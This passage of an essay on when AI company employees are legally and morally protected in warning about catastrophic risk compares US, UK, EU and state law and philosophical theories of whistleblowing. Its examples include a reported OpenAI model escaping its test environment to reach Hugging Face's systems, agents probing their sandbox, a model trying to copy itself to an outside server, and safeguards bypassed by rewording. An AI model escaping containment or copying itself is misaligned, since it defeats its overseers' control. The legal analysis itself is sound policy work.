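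The calculation is much less useful for deciding what the biologist should do. Depending on her two guesses, the probability could be anywhere from 0.06 to 4.5 percent, a range that includes the 0.2 percent threshold. She could change the answer by changing either guess.

It also treats each warning as if it were the only one. If 200 employees gave warnings as uncertain as hers, about 199 would be false. Officials might then pay less attention, so that a true warning prevented only 1 percent of the deaths instead of 10 percent. *B* would fall to 100 lives, and the threshold would rise to about 2 percent, above her estimate. An employee can't properly account for this because she doesn't know how many others are warning the same officials.

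People may also adjust their estimates to suit what they want to do. An employee who wants to warn can imagine a larger disaster. If she puts all 8 billion human lives into the formula and keeps *C* at 2, she should warn whenever the chance is above one in 4 billion. With a disaster that large, the evidence hardly matters. Managers have the opposite incentive, since a low estimate lets them release the product. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that organizations without strong safeguards will tend to favor people whose safety assessments are less cautious.

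Finally, the formula counts harms and benefits to everyone, but it is the employee who suffers the retaliation. A warning that is well worth giving for society's sake can still ruin her. This is a good reason to protect warnings about small chances of huge disasters. Writing the formula into a statute would be a mistake, though, because the parties would argue about made-up values of *B* and *C*.

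### Protecting disclosures that lower the risk

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting an employee who reasonably believes that her disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. The suggestion is for a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of thinking). She credits the idea to H. Wu's paper *AI Whistleblowers*, which she dates to March 2025.

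Contractors would do much of the work in such a project. Federal law already protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, under a program piloted in 2013 and made permanent in 2016. Hastings-Woodhouse worries that contractors could not prove such a danger, because the nature and timing of AI risks are hard to predict and experts disagree widely about them. New abilities can surprise even a model's developers. She would broaden the requirement to protect people who report dangers of uncertain likelihood.

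Under this change, the biologist would need to show only that telling an official could reasonably be expected to lower the 0.5 percent chance, not that 0.5 percent is high enough to count as a danger. If the official's questions led the company to improve its safeguards and cut the chance to 0.4 percent, that would save ten lives on average.

The proposal also accounts for the harm a disclosure can do. An employee who published instructions for making a pathogen could hardly claim to believe she was making a catastrophe less likely. The danger standard has no such check, so legislators have to control reckless disclosures by restricting who may receive them.

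However, the employee would have to predict both how dangerous the model is and how the recipient will react. A company could argue that telling California's Office of Emergency Services would change nothing, because the office has no clear power over companies. Employees would then have the weakest protection when reporting to the officials with the least power. An employee who thought a disaster was almost inevitable might not qualify, since she would doubt that speaking could help. A legislature could avoid these problems by presuming that a report to a responsible official reduces the risk.

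Companies could also object that almost any fear would qualify. Even a reduction from one in a million to one in two million would count. Someone who dislikes a product could argue that any disclosure that delays it must lower the chance of a catastrophe, because researchers get more time to make AI safe. This objection is strong because the proposal, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, sets no minimum for either the original risk or the reduction.

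A legislature could require a "material" reduction, which would exclude the silliest claims but bring back the question of how large a chance must be to matter.

The law could also require documented evidence, such as test logs or internal messages. This would exclude pure speculation and make claims easier to check. But the company controls most of the documents, so it could weaken future claims by writing less down. The rule would also give employees a reason to copy confidential files before they speak, which could get them fired. A better rule would require the employee to state the facts behind her concern and explain how they could lead to a catastrophe. The body armor designer and the biologist could both have done this without copying any files.

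The third possible limit is to compare the employee with her peers. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting a belief if a reasonable person with similar expertise, in equivalent circumstances, "would believe the same." They propose this for whistleblowing in general, but it would fit the probability proposal well. Whether the employee is a software engineer or a biologist, her fear about pathogens would have to make sense to others in her field who had seen what she saw.

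### Whose judgment counts when experts disagree

A peer test is easiest to use when the peers agree, but in AI safety they often disagree, even about how hard the problem is. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic as saying in 2023 that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. People who work on the same systems also disagree. In 2026 OpenAI's research leaders described vigorous daily arguments over safety, and the three researchers the company fired that fall had been worried about designs it was developing.

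A small difference in wording can therefore decide a case. The Federal Circuit's test for federal employees is whether a disinterested observer *could* reasonably reach the employee's conclusion. Ganz and Koch's guide requires that a reasonable peer *would* reach it. Suppose 100 biologists review the same test results and 30 of them have sound reasons for thinking the model is dangerous. An employee who agrees with them has a good argument under the "could" test. Under the "would" test, her employer can call some of the other 70 as witnesses and argue that a typical expert disagrees with her.

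"Could" is the better word for warnings of catastrophe. If 30 percent of competent experts believe a danger is real, an official has enough reason to look into it, and insiders' warnings are most valuable when the majority has missed something. But a court would have to check that the minority reasons from relevant facts, because a company's critics could otherwise always find someone with credentials who agrees with them.

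The choice of peers also matters. If the relevant experts are the employee's colleagues, their judgment may reflect the company's culture and their equity in it. Experts who campaign for a pause in AI development have commitments that may also affect their judgment. A jury has neither problem but knows little about the subject.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes a possible model at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. Ideally, the panel's members know the subject and work outside her chain of command, and she can appeal. For an AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a surrogate could argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous. A panel like this could give a court a credible opinion on whether the employee's fear was reasonable at the time. Its verdict should not be final, because a panel appointed and paid by an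 AI company would have an incentive to find nothing wrong.

### Predicting the Hugging Face breach

Sayidali and colleagues say the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who warned the government beforehand.

The answer depends a lot on what she knew. Suppose she told an official in June only that AI agents were becoming good at hacking and that one would escape someday. She would have been right, but she would not have identified a system, date or cause. Her warning would be much like the general complaint about the Environmental Protection Agency and would probably fail for the same reason.

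Now suppose she had logs showing agents repeatedly probing the edges of their test environment, and knew the company was about to run a larger test there with weaker restrictions. She would do well on the *Chambers* factors of likelihood and timing. It shouldn't matter that she couldn't have named the vulnerability, since an engineer can show that a cooling system is inadequate without knowing which pipe will burst.

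She would find it harder to establish the consequences, since she would still have to explain why the public was in danger and not only Hugging Face. The federal bill would help by adding national security to the list of dangers. But she would also have to believe that OpenAI had failed to respond appropriately, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) identifies as a limit on the bill's danger standard. She could probably meet that condition if she had reported the logs and her managers had scheduled the test anyway. SB 53 would help less because its threshold for harm is high.

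Under the probability proposal, she could say that fixing the test environment would make a later, worse escape less likely. That claim seems reasonable, and she wouldn't have to pretend that this breach would be a catastrophe.

The simple calculation also supports her warning. Suppose a false alarm would cost $1 million, mainly by delaying the test for a few days, and a true alarm would prevent $19 million in damage. The threshold is then 5 percent, and with those logs she could easily think the chance of an escape was higher.

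### General warnings of extinction

Suppose a researcher resigns from an AI company and announces that AI could kill everyone. She sincerely believes this, and several eminent scientists agree with her. Her warning may be the hardest kind to protect, even though the harm she describes would meet any casualty threshold.

She has not said which system is dangerous, what it would do or when, so a judge could call the danger ill-defined even though human extinction would affect everyone. Her claim about probability is also hard to assess, because she can't cite a past extinction and her estimate depends on a longer chain of guesses than the biologist's. SB 53 would require her to connect her fear to her own company's models and to a "specific and substantial danger," which a statement about AI in general doesn't do.

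The probability proposal might cover her if she reasonably believed that her announcement would lead governments to act. But so many people have already given this warning that it's hard to say how much one more would change. The simple calculation supports her too easily, because with 8 billion lives at stake it would support almost anyone, including someone with no evidence.

Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, is more optimistic. He told TechTarget that about 45 states recognize the public policy exception to at-will dismissal, and he thinks it should cover an AI developer with "a valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact." That could include fears of extinction, but a court would still have to decide whether the concern was valid.

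It may not matter much that whistleblower law fits this warning badly. The federal statute protects employees who disclose information, and a general opinion about AI reveals little that the public doesn't already know. The researcher mainly needs protection from contracts that forbid criticism and from losing equity she has already earned. The Right to Warn letter's first principle covers both, and a legislature could adopt it without deciding whether her fear is reasonable.

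Whistleblower law matters more if an employee's fear comes from something she saw at work. Perhaps the company's newest model tried to copy itself to an outside server in 3 of 40 tests, and managers plan to give it wider access next month. If she reports that to an official, she has identified a system, a behavior and a date. She has to show that a reasonable person with her training could see those tests and think the plan was dangerous. She doesn't have to persuade a judge that everyone on Earth could eventually die as a result, even if she believes it.

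## How the required belief changes with who is told

The researcher whose company's model tried to copy itself in 3 of 40 tests could take her logs to her manager, the attorney general or a newspaper. If she has misread them, the harm depends on whom she told. Her manager can ask whoever ran the tests and get an answer within hours. An official needs longer and may have to rely on what the company tells him. Newspaper readers can't check the claim, and many will never see a correction.

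It therefore makes sense to require stronger grounds for telling a wider audience. A wider audience increases *C*, the harm a false warning does, and so raises the threshold for warning, *C* / (*B* + *C*). Suppose the benefit of a true warning, *B*, is $20 million in prevented damage. A false warning would cost $1,000 if the employee told her manager, $50,000 if she told an official, and $5 million if she told a newspaper. The threshold is then about 0.005 percent for the manager, 0.25 percent for the official and 20 percent for the newspaper.

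These figures assume that the recipient would fix the problem and that nobody else would. If an official who already knows is 90 percent likely to fix it, also telling the newspaper adds only $2 million in expected benefit, and the threshold for going to the newspaper rises to 71 percent. If the official has refused to act, that threshold falls back to 20 percent. A legislature therefore has reason to demand better evidence from an employee who goes public and to require her to try the authorities first.

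British law varies the required belief according to who is told. Most American whistleblower statutes instead list who may receive a report, require the same belief whichever of them is told, and don't protect disclosures to anyone else.

### Britain's tiers

Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker must always reasonably believe that her information "tends to show" a danger or another listed wrong, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. Sections 43C to 43H add conditions that depend on whom she tells.

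| Recipient | What she must also reasonably believe | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Her employer, or someone else responsible for the problem (43C) | Nothing more about the danger | None |
| A lawyer (43D) | Nothing more | She is seeking legal advice |
| A government minister (43E) | Nothing more | Ministers appoint her employer or some of its members |
| A prescribed body, usually a regulator (43F) | The allegation is substantially true and within the body's remit | None |
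| Anyone else, including the press (43G) | The allegation is substantially true | No personal gain; a listed reason for going outside; disclosure is reasonable in all the circumstances |
| Anyone else, in a grave case (43H) | The allegation is substantially true | No personal gain; the failure is "exceptionally serious"; disclosure is reasonable in all the circumstances |

The difference between "tends to show" and "substantially true" matters when the evidence is ambiguous. A tester at Google DeepMind in London could tell her manager that some logs seem to show a model copying itself, even if she half suspects a bug in the test. Before she tells a regulator that the model is trying to escape, she has to believe it. She could still report what she does believe, that the logs show copying attempts nobody has explained, so the rule encourages her not to overstate what she knows.

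To use section 43G, an employee needs one of three reasons for going outside her employer and the regulator. The first is that she reasonably expects her employer to punish her for reporting to either of them. The second is that she has already told one of them much the same thing. The third is that there is no prescribed body for the problem and she reasonably believes her employer would hide or destroy the evidence. A tribunal then decides whether going outside was reasonable, taking into account whom she told, how serious the problem was, and what the employer or regulator did about any earlier report.

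Section 43H lets her skip those reasons. She needs only a reasonable belief that her allegation is true, but the failure itself must be exceptionally serious. If a later test shows that the model was harmless, her employer could argue that there was never an exceptionally serious failure, however sensible her fear was at the time. A drafter copying this section should apply the words "reasonably believes" to the seriousness of the failure as well.

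### The European conditions for going public

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive applies the same reasonable-grounds test whether an employee tells her company, an authority or the public. She may go to an authority without telling her company first, but if she goes public, Article 15 protects her only in certain circumstances.

An employee can go public if she has already reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within the deadline. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. She can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do so if she reasonably believes that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or has little prospect of success, for example because the authority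 is colluding with the company.

The exception for imminent danger would probably matter most in AI, because a company could release a model well before the three months are up. One example is a company about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them. But the Directive covers only breaches of EU law, so it would not protect an employee who warned the public about a lawful release, even if the danger was immediate.

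The European approach seems easier for an employee to follow than the British one because she doesn't have to guess whether a tribunal will find her choice reasonable "in all the circumstances." She does have to judge how urgent the danger is and whether the authority will act.

### California's anonymous channel

SB 53 varies the belief it requires only for reports made inside the company. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code (FindLaw, 2026) requires large frontier developers to run a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports by covered employees. An employee can use this process in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she also has reasonable cause for her belief. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and, at least quarterly, share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, excluding anyone a report accuses.

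Suppose a covered employee who monitors AI agents sees a colleague's message: "It got out again last night." She thinks a model has escaped onto the internet and reports this through the anonymous channel. In fact, the agent had got out of a maze in a video game, which she could have learned from the first line of the log. Because only five people received the message, her manager works out who wrote the report and takes her off the team.

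She was entitled to use the channel because she was sincere. But anyone else in her job would have opened the log before reporting an escape, so she probably lacked reasonable cause, and the ban on retaliation doesn't protect her. The rule that shifts the burden of proof to the company doesn't help either, because she has no protected disclosure. The Institute for Law & AI identified this gap, and adds that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to find out who wrote a report, and that a company can make the search easier by letting only covered employees use the channel.

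She might argue instead that a channel isn't "reasonable" if managers can identify and punish the people who use it. An employee can sue over any violation of section 1107.1, including failure to provide a proper channel, and a judge might be sympathetic. But if her manager identified her from what she wrote, the company could reply that the channel itself had kept her name secret.

Even an employee with excellent evidence could lack protection if she reports through the company's official channel. The ban on retaliation covers reports to a person with authority over her, or to "another covered employee" with authority to investigate or correct the problem. If the company's lawyers run the channel, they may be neither. Section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking to any employee with authority to investigate, but it doesn't cover warnings about lawful dangers. A court would probably try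 to avoid the absurd result that a report through the official channel is less protected than an email to her boss. The Institute for Law & AI also worries that a channel run by in-house lawyers would deter employees, since those lawyers owe their duty to the company.

There is a case for a lower standard of belief for reports made through a company's anonymous internal channel than for reports to the government. A company can read a mistaken report with little effort. It has a legitimate interest in being able to discipline careless staff, but when it punishes someone for an honest anonymous report, her colleagues learn not to use the channel. Legislators could protect every good-faith report made through the channel and forbid attempts to identify the author, while still requiring reasonable cause for reports to the government.

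### When reporting danger is the job

Reporting problems is part of a safety researcher's job, and American courts have sometimes treated such reports as ordinary work, not whistleblowing. In *Willis v. Department of Agriculture* (1998), the Federal Circuit ruled against a federal conservation official who had found that farms were breaking their conservation plans. Checking the farms was his job, so the judges thought his reports were not the kind of disclosure the Whistleblower Protection Act was meant to encourage. Congress has since changed the act to protect reports made in the normal course of an employee's duties, though employees whose main job is investigating wrongdoing may have to prove more.

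California changed its general statute too. For many years, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covered only reports to government agencies, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a law firm's guide to the state's employment law. The section now also covers internal reports, including those that are part of the employee's job. A judge can tell the jury this using the model instruction in Justia's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2012), which also says that the content of the disclosure matters, not the employee's motive.

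SB 53 contains no such clause. A company could argue that legislators knew how to protect this kind of report and chose not to in section 1107.1. That would be a strange reading, because the section protects only people whose job is to assess, manage or address serious risks. If it excluded reports they make as part of that job, it would protect hardly any of their internal warnings. A court should reject the argument, but a tester deciding what to write in her report can't be certain that it will.

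The federal bill doesn't address this either, and the omission is more dangerous there because the bill covers every kind of worker. A judge could exclude safety testers, and the bill's protection for internal reports would still cover other workers.

Ganz and Koch recommend protecting these reports "without heightened scrutiny," so that a tester would not have to prove more than anyone else. Drafters could do this by copying the clause from section 1102.5 into SB 53 and the federal bill. The clause would protect a tester whose manager fired her for finding a danger. Most test reports reveal no danger, and a tester who did report one would still have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. This answers an objection employers might raise, that every tester would become a permanent whistleblower whom they could never dismiss.

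### Which officials count

SB 53 protects catastrophic-risk warnings to "the Attorney General" or "a federal authority." Luskin finds it unclear whether this means California's attorney general or the federal one. It is probably California's, because section 1107.1 lets employees use the state attorney general's whistleblower hotline, and a related section (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*) requires the attorney general to publish yearly summaries of covered employees' reports. The ambiguity makes little difference, since the federal attorney general is surely a federal authority.

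Whether Congress is a "federal authority" matters more. Luskin considers this unclear, and the Institute for Law & AI says the phrase reads broadly but may not include members of Congress. An employee could argue that Congress counts because the California Legislature told courts to interpret SB 53 liberally, and her employer could reply that a single senator has no authority over the company. If she is reporting lawbreaking, she can rely on section 1102.5 to testify at a congressional hearing, because it covers testimony before "any public body" holding one. She would be safer writing to California's attorney general first if the danger she is warning about breaks no law.

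The U.S. Senate bill removes this doubt by naming any member or committee of Congress. For disclosures to a colleague, the employee only has to reasonably believe that the colleague has authority to deal with the problem, while SB 53 requires that the colleague actually have it. The Senate bill applies the same belief test whether the employee tells a supervisor or a member of Congress. But the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in Congress, so a senator could read a company's test results aloud in the Senate. That protection would also make it difficult to require members to keep certain details confidential. Congress could instead encourage employees to take the most hazardous details to a committee that handles secrets.

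SB 53 omits an obvious recipient for warnings of catastrophic risk, California's Office of Emergency Services. Companies send their incident reports there, but employees can report a risk to the office only if it involves a violation of law. Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI also criticize SB 53 for lacking confidentiality rules for reports to the government. This criticism is a little too harsh for hotline calls. California's hotline statute requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, though the employee has less assurance after that.

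### New York's call for reports

On September 17, 2026, New York attorney general Letitia James asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices. They can do so anonymously through her office's portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Her alert didn't identify a company or investigation. In a briefing for companies, Mondaq warned that employees' concerns might now reach her office "whether well-founded or not."

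James can accept poorly supported tips because accepting them doesn't commit her to anything. But her invitation doesn't change what employees must believe to be protected from being fired. In New York, they would still have to meet the reasonable-belief test in section 740 of the state's Labor Law.

A Californian should be more careful about telling James. Section 1102.5 would protect her if she reported lawbreaking, since it covers reports to a government agency and doesn't require the agency to be Californian. But SB 53's clause on catastrophic danger doesn't list other states' officials as recipients. If the biological-weapon tester whose company broke no law sent her results to New York instead of to her own attorney general, she could lose SB 53's protection and would then depend on staying anonymous.

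New York may be better at using what it receives. On November 17, James announced an AI enforcement unit that will also lend technical expertise to the rest of her office. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that she was still hiring lawyers for it late that month. The New York City Council is also considering paying whistleblowers a share of AI companies' fines for breaking the law, according to the Associated Press's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026). Those who warn about dangerous but lawful conduct would receive no payment, because there would be no fine to share.

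### Trade secrets and lawful dangers

An employee protected from dismissal can still be sued for revealing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity for confidential reports, and LawAI treats this immunity as the basic rule for AI whistleblowers. The violation only has to be "suspected," and the act doesn't say that the suspicion must be reasonable. An employee with a weak hunch could therefore be immune from a trade secret lawsuit even though she lacked the reasonable cause that would protect her job. But she must disclose the secret "solely" to report or investigate the suspected violation. A company could argue that she has no immunity if she also wanted to embarrass her manager or change government policy, although the same mixed motives wouldn't matter under section 1102.5.

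An employee who knows that the dangerous conduct is lawful may not have the immunity even when she shows confidential test results to her own lawyer, though a company would look foolish suing her over a private conversation that caused no loss. The act also lets a whistleblower use trade secrets in her retaliation lawsuit, but only if she reported a suspected violation and files the secrets under seal. Someone suing under SB 53 because her company fired her for warning that lawful conduct could cause a catastrophe doesn't have that express permission, even though the test results may be her best evidence.

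SB 53 has narrowed this gap indirectly. An employee who finds a serious danger at a large developer will often suspect that the company has broken its own framework or misled the public. If she does, she has immunity when she takes the evidence to an official. Congress could extend the immunity to confidential warnings about lawful dangers without extending it to disclosures to journalists, who receive information in order to publish it.

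### The air marshal who told a reporter

In July 2003, the Transportation Security Administration briefed its air marshals about a possible plot to hijack passenger planes. A few days later, it sent a text message canceling overnight missions from Las Vegas. Robert MacLean, a marshal based there, thought this was dangerous and illegal. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money. He called the inspector general's office, where an agent said nothing could be done, so he told a reporter. Members of Congress protested after the story ran, and the agency restored the missions within a day. In 2006, after learning he was the source, the agency fired him for disclosing sensitive security information.

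The Supreme Court ruled for MacLean by seven votes to two in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). The Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't cover public disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law." The agency's regulations prohibited MacLean's disclosure, but the justices held that "law" here doesn't include regulations, and that no statute had specifically prohibited it. Chief Justice John Roberts took seriously the government's warning that the ruling would endanger the public, but said that Congress or the president would have to address it. The justices left the lower tribunals to decide whether MacLean had reasonably believed that the message revealed a danger.

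Federal employees have protection for public disclosures, as MacLean's case shows, and Teresa Chambers also got her job back after talking to The Washington Post about the Park Police. Ganz and Koch's claim that protecting public disclosure is "unprecedented in the US" is therefore wrong as a general statement.

Private employees usually have much less protection when they talk to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two Boeing auditors who had given information to a Seattle newspaper. The auditors relied on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects disclosures to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, and the court refused to add the press to that list. The federal AI bill has a very similar list, so a court would probably treat a leak to the press about AI the same way.

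Copying the rule for federal employees, which protects public disclosures except those specifically prohibited by law, might not help much either. An AI company could argue that trade secret statutes specifically prohibit disclosing its test results, so the exception might cover most of what an AI employee knows.

### Should the law protect going public?

Publicity can work when officials won't or can't act. MacLean had tried two official routes before he told the reporter, and OpenAI changed its exit agreements within a week of the Vox story. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes how Christopher Wylie, a former worker at the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, risked liability for breaking his nondisclosure agreement to reveal that the firm had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. Several federal inquiries followed. These cases show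 that publicity can move people who had ignored a problem or didn't know about it, but they don't show how often it helps, because they are successes that became famous.

The argument is especially strong when the danger breaks no law, because an official who receives the warning may have no power to stop the company. Customers, investors and voters can put pressure on it without waiting for a new law. Ganz and Koch say the main deterrent to whistleblowers is the belief that nobody will act. The deadlines they want for agencies would do little to change that belief if agencies could miss them without consequence. A right to go public after a missed deadline would give both the agency and the company a reason to respond.

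A mistaken public warning is very hard to undo. The company may be unable to correct it without revealing more secrets, and its customers may leave before anyone has checked the facts. The company might also respond to a new right to warn the public by letting fewer employees see safety results, leaving fewer people able to notice a danger and report it to anyone, including officials.

Some information, such as the details of a model's dangerous capabilities, is also hazardous in itself. Hijackers could similarly have learned from MacLean's disclosure which flights had no marshals. His agency could put marshals back on the planes the next day, but an AI company may need weeks to repair a safeguard, and it can't repair copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

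An employee can often describe a danger without explaining how to exploit it. She could say that a released model gives expert help with pathogens, that simple rewording gets past its safeguards, and that the company has known this for two months. She wouldn't have to publish the wording or the model's answers. Even this description would encourage some people to look for the weakness, so it should come after a real attempt to get it fixed. Reporters would find her claim harder to verify without the details. They could ask an outside expert to examine the evidence privately, but a rule that protected only the published story wouldn't protect her for showing the expert her files.

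Employees can give a general warning without revealing anything confidential. Former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the New York City Council in October 2026 that the companies were reckless. One of them, Jacob Coxon, said he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. The Right to Warn signatories also wanted protection for publishing confidential information when other processes had failed.

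A legislature could adopt a narrower version that protects an employee who reasonably believes her specific claims are substantially true, has told an authority able to receive them, and has waited a fixed period without a substantive answer. It could waive the wait if she reasonably believes serious harm is imminent. It could also exclude disclosures of model weights, working attack methods and weapon instructions from protection in every case.

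The hardest rule to draft is for the case where the authority answers on time and says that the company may continue. If the employee may then go public because she disagrees, requiring her to report first does little more than delay disclosure. But if she may not, an official can end her protection by writing back, even if the official is wrong or has no power over lawful conduct. One compromise is to let her go public unless the authority has examined the danger and explained why it considers the danger acceptable. A letter saying only that the company has broken no law would not prevent her from going public.

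## What an employee must believe for disclosure to be morally right

A whistleblower statute limits whom an employer may punish, but an employee would have to decide whether she ought to speak even if no statute existed. Philosophers have debated this question since around 1980, mostly with engineers and civil servants in mind. They disagree about what she must believe, how good her evidence must be, and whether she has to be right.

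Many of them think disclosure needs a justification because it is wrong in some respect. Boot, in *Classified public whistleblowing*, argues that leaking government secrets breaks a promise, breaks the obligations of the leaker's job, and disregards the way a democracy has allocated power. He calls it a "pro tanto" wrong, one that stronger reasons can outweigh. An AI researcher has also made promises and accepted a job, but her managers hold no public office, so the argument from democracy mostly doesn't apply to her. Her promise also counts for less if the company got it by threatening to take away equity she had already earned.

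Eslami (2023), in *Pro Tanto Wrongness and the Case of Whistleblowing*, replies that whistleblowing could just as easily be called pro tanto right, and that both labels are mistaken. If he is correct, the employee doesn't have to justify her disclosure merely because it is whistleblowing. She still needs some grounds for it, because a false warning can hurt people whether or not she owed the company her silence.

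### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed what later writers call the standard theory, which Lee (2006) quotes in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. It is a "rule of thumb" for engineers and other workers in large corporations who are considering going public about an unsafe product. Going public is permissible if three conditions hold, and obligatory if two more also hold.

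| Condition | Needed for | What the employee has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| The product will do "serious and considerable" harm | Permission | Serious harm is coming |
| She has told her superiors | Permission | Nothing more about the danger |
| Having got no satisfaction, she has exhausted the company's channels, including the board | Permission | Nobody inside has dealt with the problem |
| She has documents that "would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that she is right and the company's policy is wrong | Obligation | A neutral reader of her evidence would agree with her |
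| She has strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm | Obligation | Someone will act on the warning in time |

The word "will" makes the harm condition too strict for warnings about catastrophe. The biologist who put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 200 doesn't believe the model will kill anyone. If the condition is read literally, she is never permitted to go public, however many people could die. It makes more sense to count exposing people to a serious risk as a harm, and then ask whether the risk is large enough to justify a warning.

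De George's three conditions for permission don't require evidence. An employee who made a wild guess, complained all the way up to the board and happened to be right would meet all three. De George presumably assumed that she had reasons. The simplest fix is to also require a reasonable belief that serious harm is likely enough to matter, which would bring his test for permission close to the legal tests.

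De George's test for when disclosure is obligatory is far stricter than the legal tests. Courts typically require only that a reasonable person could share the employee's belief, but De George requires her to have documents that would convince a reasonable person. Few employees could meet this condition for AI risk, because experts disagree so much about it.

Strong evidence that publicity will work is even harder to get. When Kelsey Piper published her story about OpenAI's exit agreements, nobody could have known that the company would back down within a week. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* paraphrases the condition so that the employee must only "reasonably believe" publicity will work, which is a much easier test. De George's own wording perversely implies that employees have no duty to criticize a company that always ignores its critics.

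De George therefore permits many more disclosures than he requires. Some writers on engineering ethics reject this distinction. *Whistle-blowing and morality*, a paper on professional codes, quotes a textbook's claim that disclosure is obligatory whenever it is permissible, because engineers must put public safety first.

 That is too demanding for AI employees, who may have nothing firmer than a reasonable fear and could lose their careers over it.

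### Davis's complicity theory

Davis (1996) argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that the standard theory doesn't fit what we know about real whistleblowers. He tests his own theory on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. The night before the launch in January 1986, Boisjoly and his colleagues warned that cold weather could make the boosters' rubber seals fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. Boisjoly then testified before the presidential commission that investigated the disaster.

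Davis raises three objections to the standard theory. First, the theory treats whistleblowing as a duty to prevent serious harm when doing so requires little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often sacrifice a great deal. Second, there may be no harm left to prevent. The astronauts were already dead when Boisjoly testified, and a false official record is a harm only in a stretched sense of the word. Third, whistleblowers often fail, so a duty that depends on success would apply to few of them.

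De George's defenders can answer most of these objections. His conditions are meant to be sufficient, so a witness before a public inquiry might have a duty to tell the truth for some other reason. Boisjoly's testimony could also have helped to prevent a second accident. De George can say that whistleblowers who fail were permitted to speak but not obliged to. The objection about harm to the whistleblower is harder to answer, because none of the five conditions mentions it.

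Davis's complicity theory bases the duty to disclose on the employee's own part in a wrong. Jing, in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, explains that on this view complicity is wrong in itself, so an employee ought to disclose if doing so lets her avoid it. The theory applies to people who belong to an organization voluntarily and learned what they know through their work there. Such a person must believe that the organization is doing something seriously wrong, and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

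Under the complicity theory, an employee does not have to believe that anyone will act on her disclosure. Suppose the biological-weapon tester's company falsely tells the public that its tests found nothing alarming, and people believe this partly because the company employs testers like her. She ought to correct the lie even if she expects the model to stay on sale.

Davis's theory might imply that a cleaner who finds her results in a wastebasket has no such duty, since his work contributes almost nothing to the lie. That seems wrong if he could save lives with a phone call, because the people at risk need a warning whether or not the person who gives it shares the guilt. The theory explains well why insiders have a special duty, but it can't account for everything people owe to those in danger.

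The truth requirement is also puzzling. The engineer who misread the slide believed that her company had broken its promise about biological risk. If she was a web developer who couldn't see the full results, her belief was justified but false, so she had no duty to report it, but she couldn't have known this. Once an employee has checked her evidence as well as she can, she has no further way to tell whether her belief is true, so the requirement can't help her decide. It only helps other people judge afterward whether she had a duty or reasonably thought she did.

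### When nobody has done wrong

The complicity theory requires wrongdoing, and so do many definitions of whistleblowing. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* defines a whistleblower as someone who passes on information about what she justifiably believes to be "serious moral or legal wrongdoing." Boot's justification for leaking secrets also depends on grave wrongdoing by the government.

Many lawful acts are morally wrong. A company that knows its model gives expert help with biological weapons, and releases it anyway to beat a rival, may be doing something terrible even if no statute forbids it. Davis's theory therefore covers many warnings that the violation standard leaves out.

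But some dangers are nobody's fault. Suppose a model passed every sensible test and is now on sale. A tester then discovers that users can combine it with new laboratory software to make a pathogen. Her managers haven't heard about it yet, so they have done nothing wrong that she could be complicit in. If they learn of the danger and ignore it, they do wrong, and she then has a duty to expose that wrongdoing. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would leave a similar gap.

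The gap matters less in ethics than in law, because the tester has other duties. A driver who sees that a bridge has collapsed should stop the cars behind him without first asking whose fault it was. De George's theory handles this case better, because harm is enough to make disclosure permissible. His test for when disclosure is obligatory requires the company's policy to be wrong, but an honest mistake can make a policy wrong.

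Disagreements about probability are harder. Suppose the managers think a release has a 0.1 percent chance of leading to mass deaths, the tester thinks the chance is 5 percent, and both estimates are reasonable on the evidence. If she is right, the company is exposing millions of people to a grave danger they never accepted. Some philosophers would call that wrong even though the managers are blameless. Others would say the managers act wrongly only if they ignore what they could have known. Under Davis's theory, she has a duty to disclose on the first view but not on the second. Many disputes inside AI companies are probably of this kind.

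She doesn't have to settle that question before she warns anyone. She can report the danger and her reasons for the 5 percent figure without saying that her managers have behaved badly.

### Bok on accuracy, loyalty and accusation

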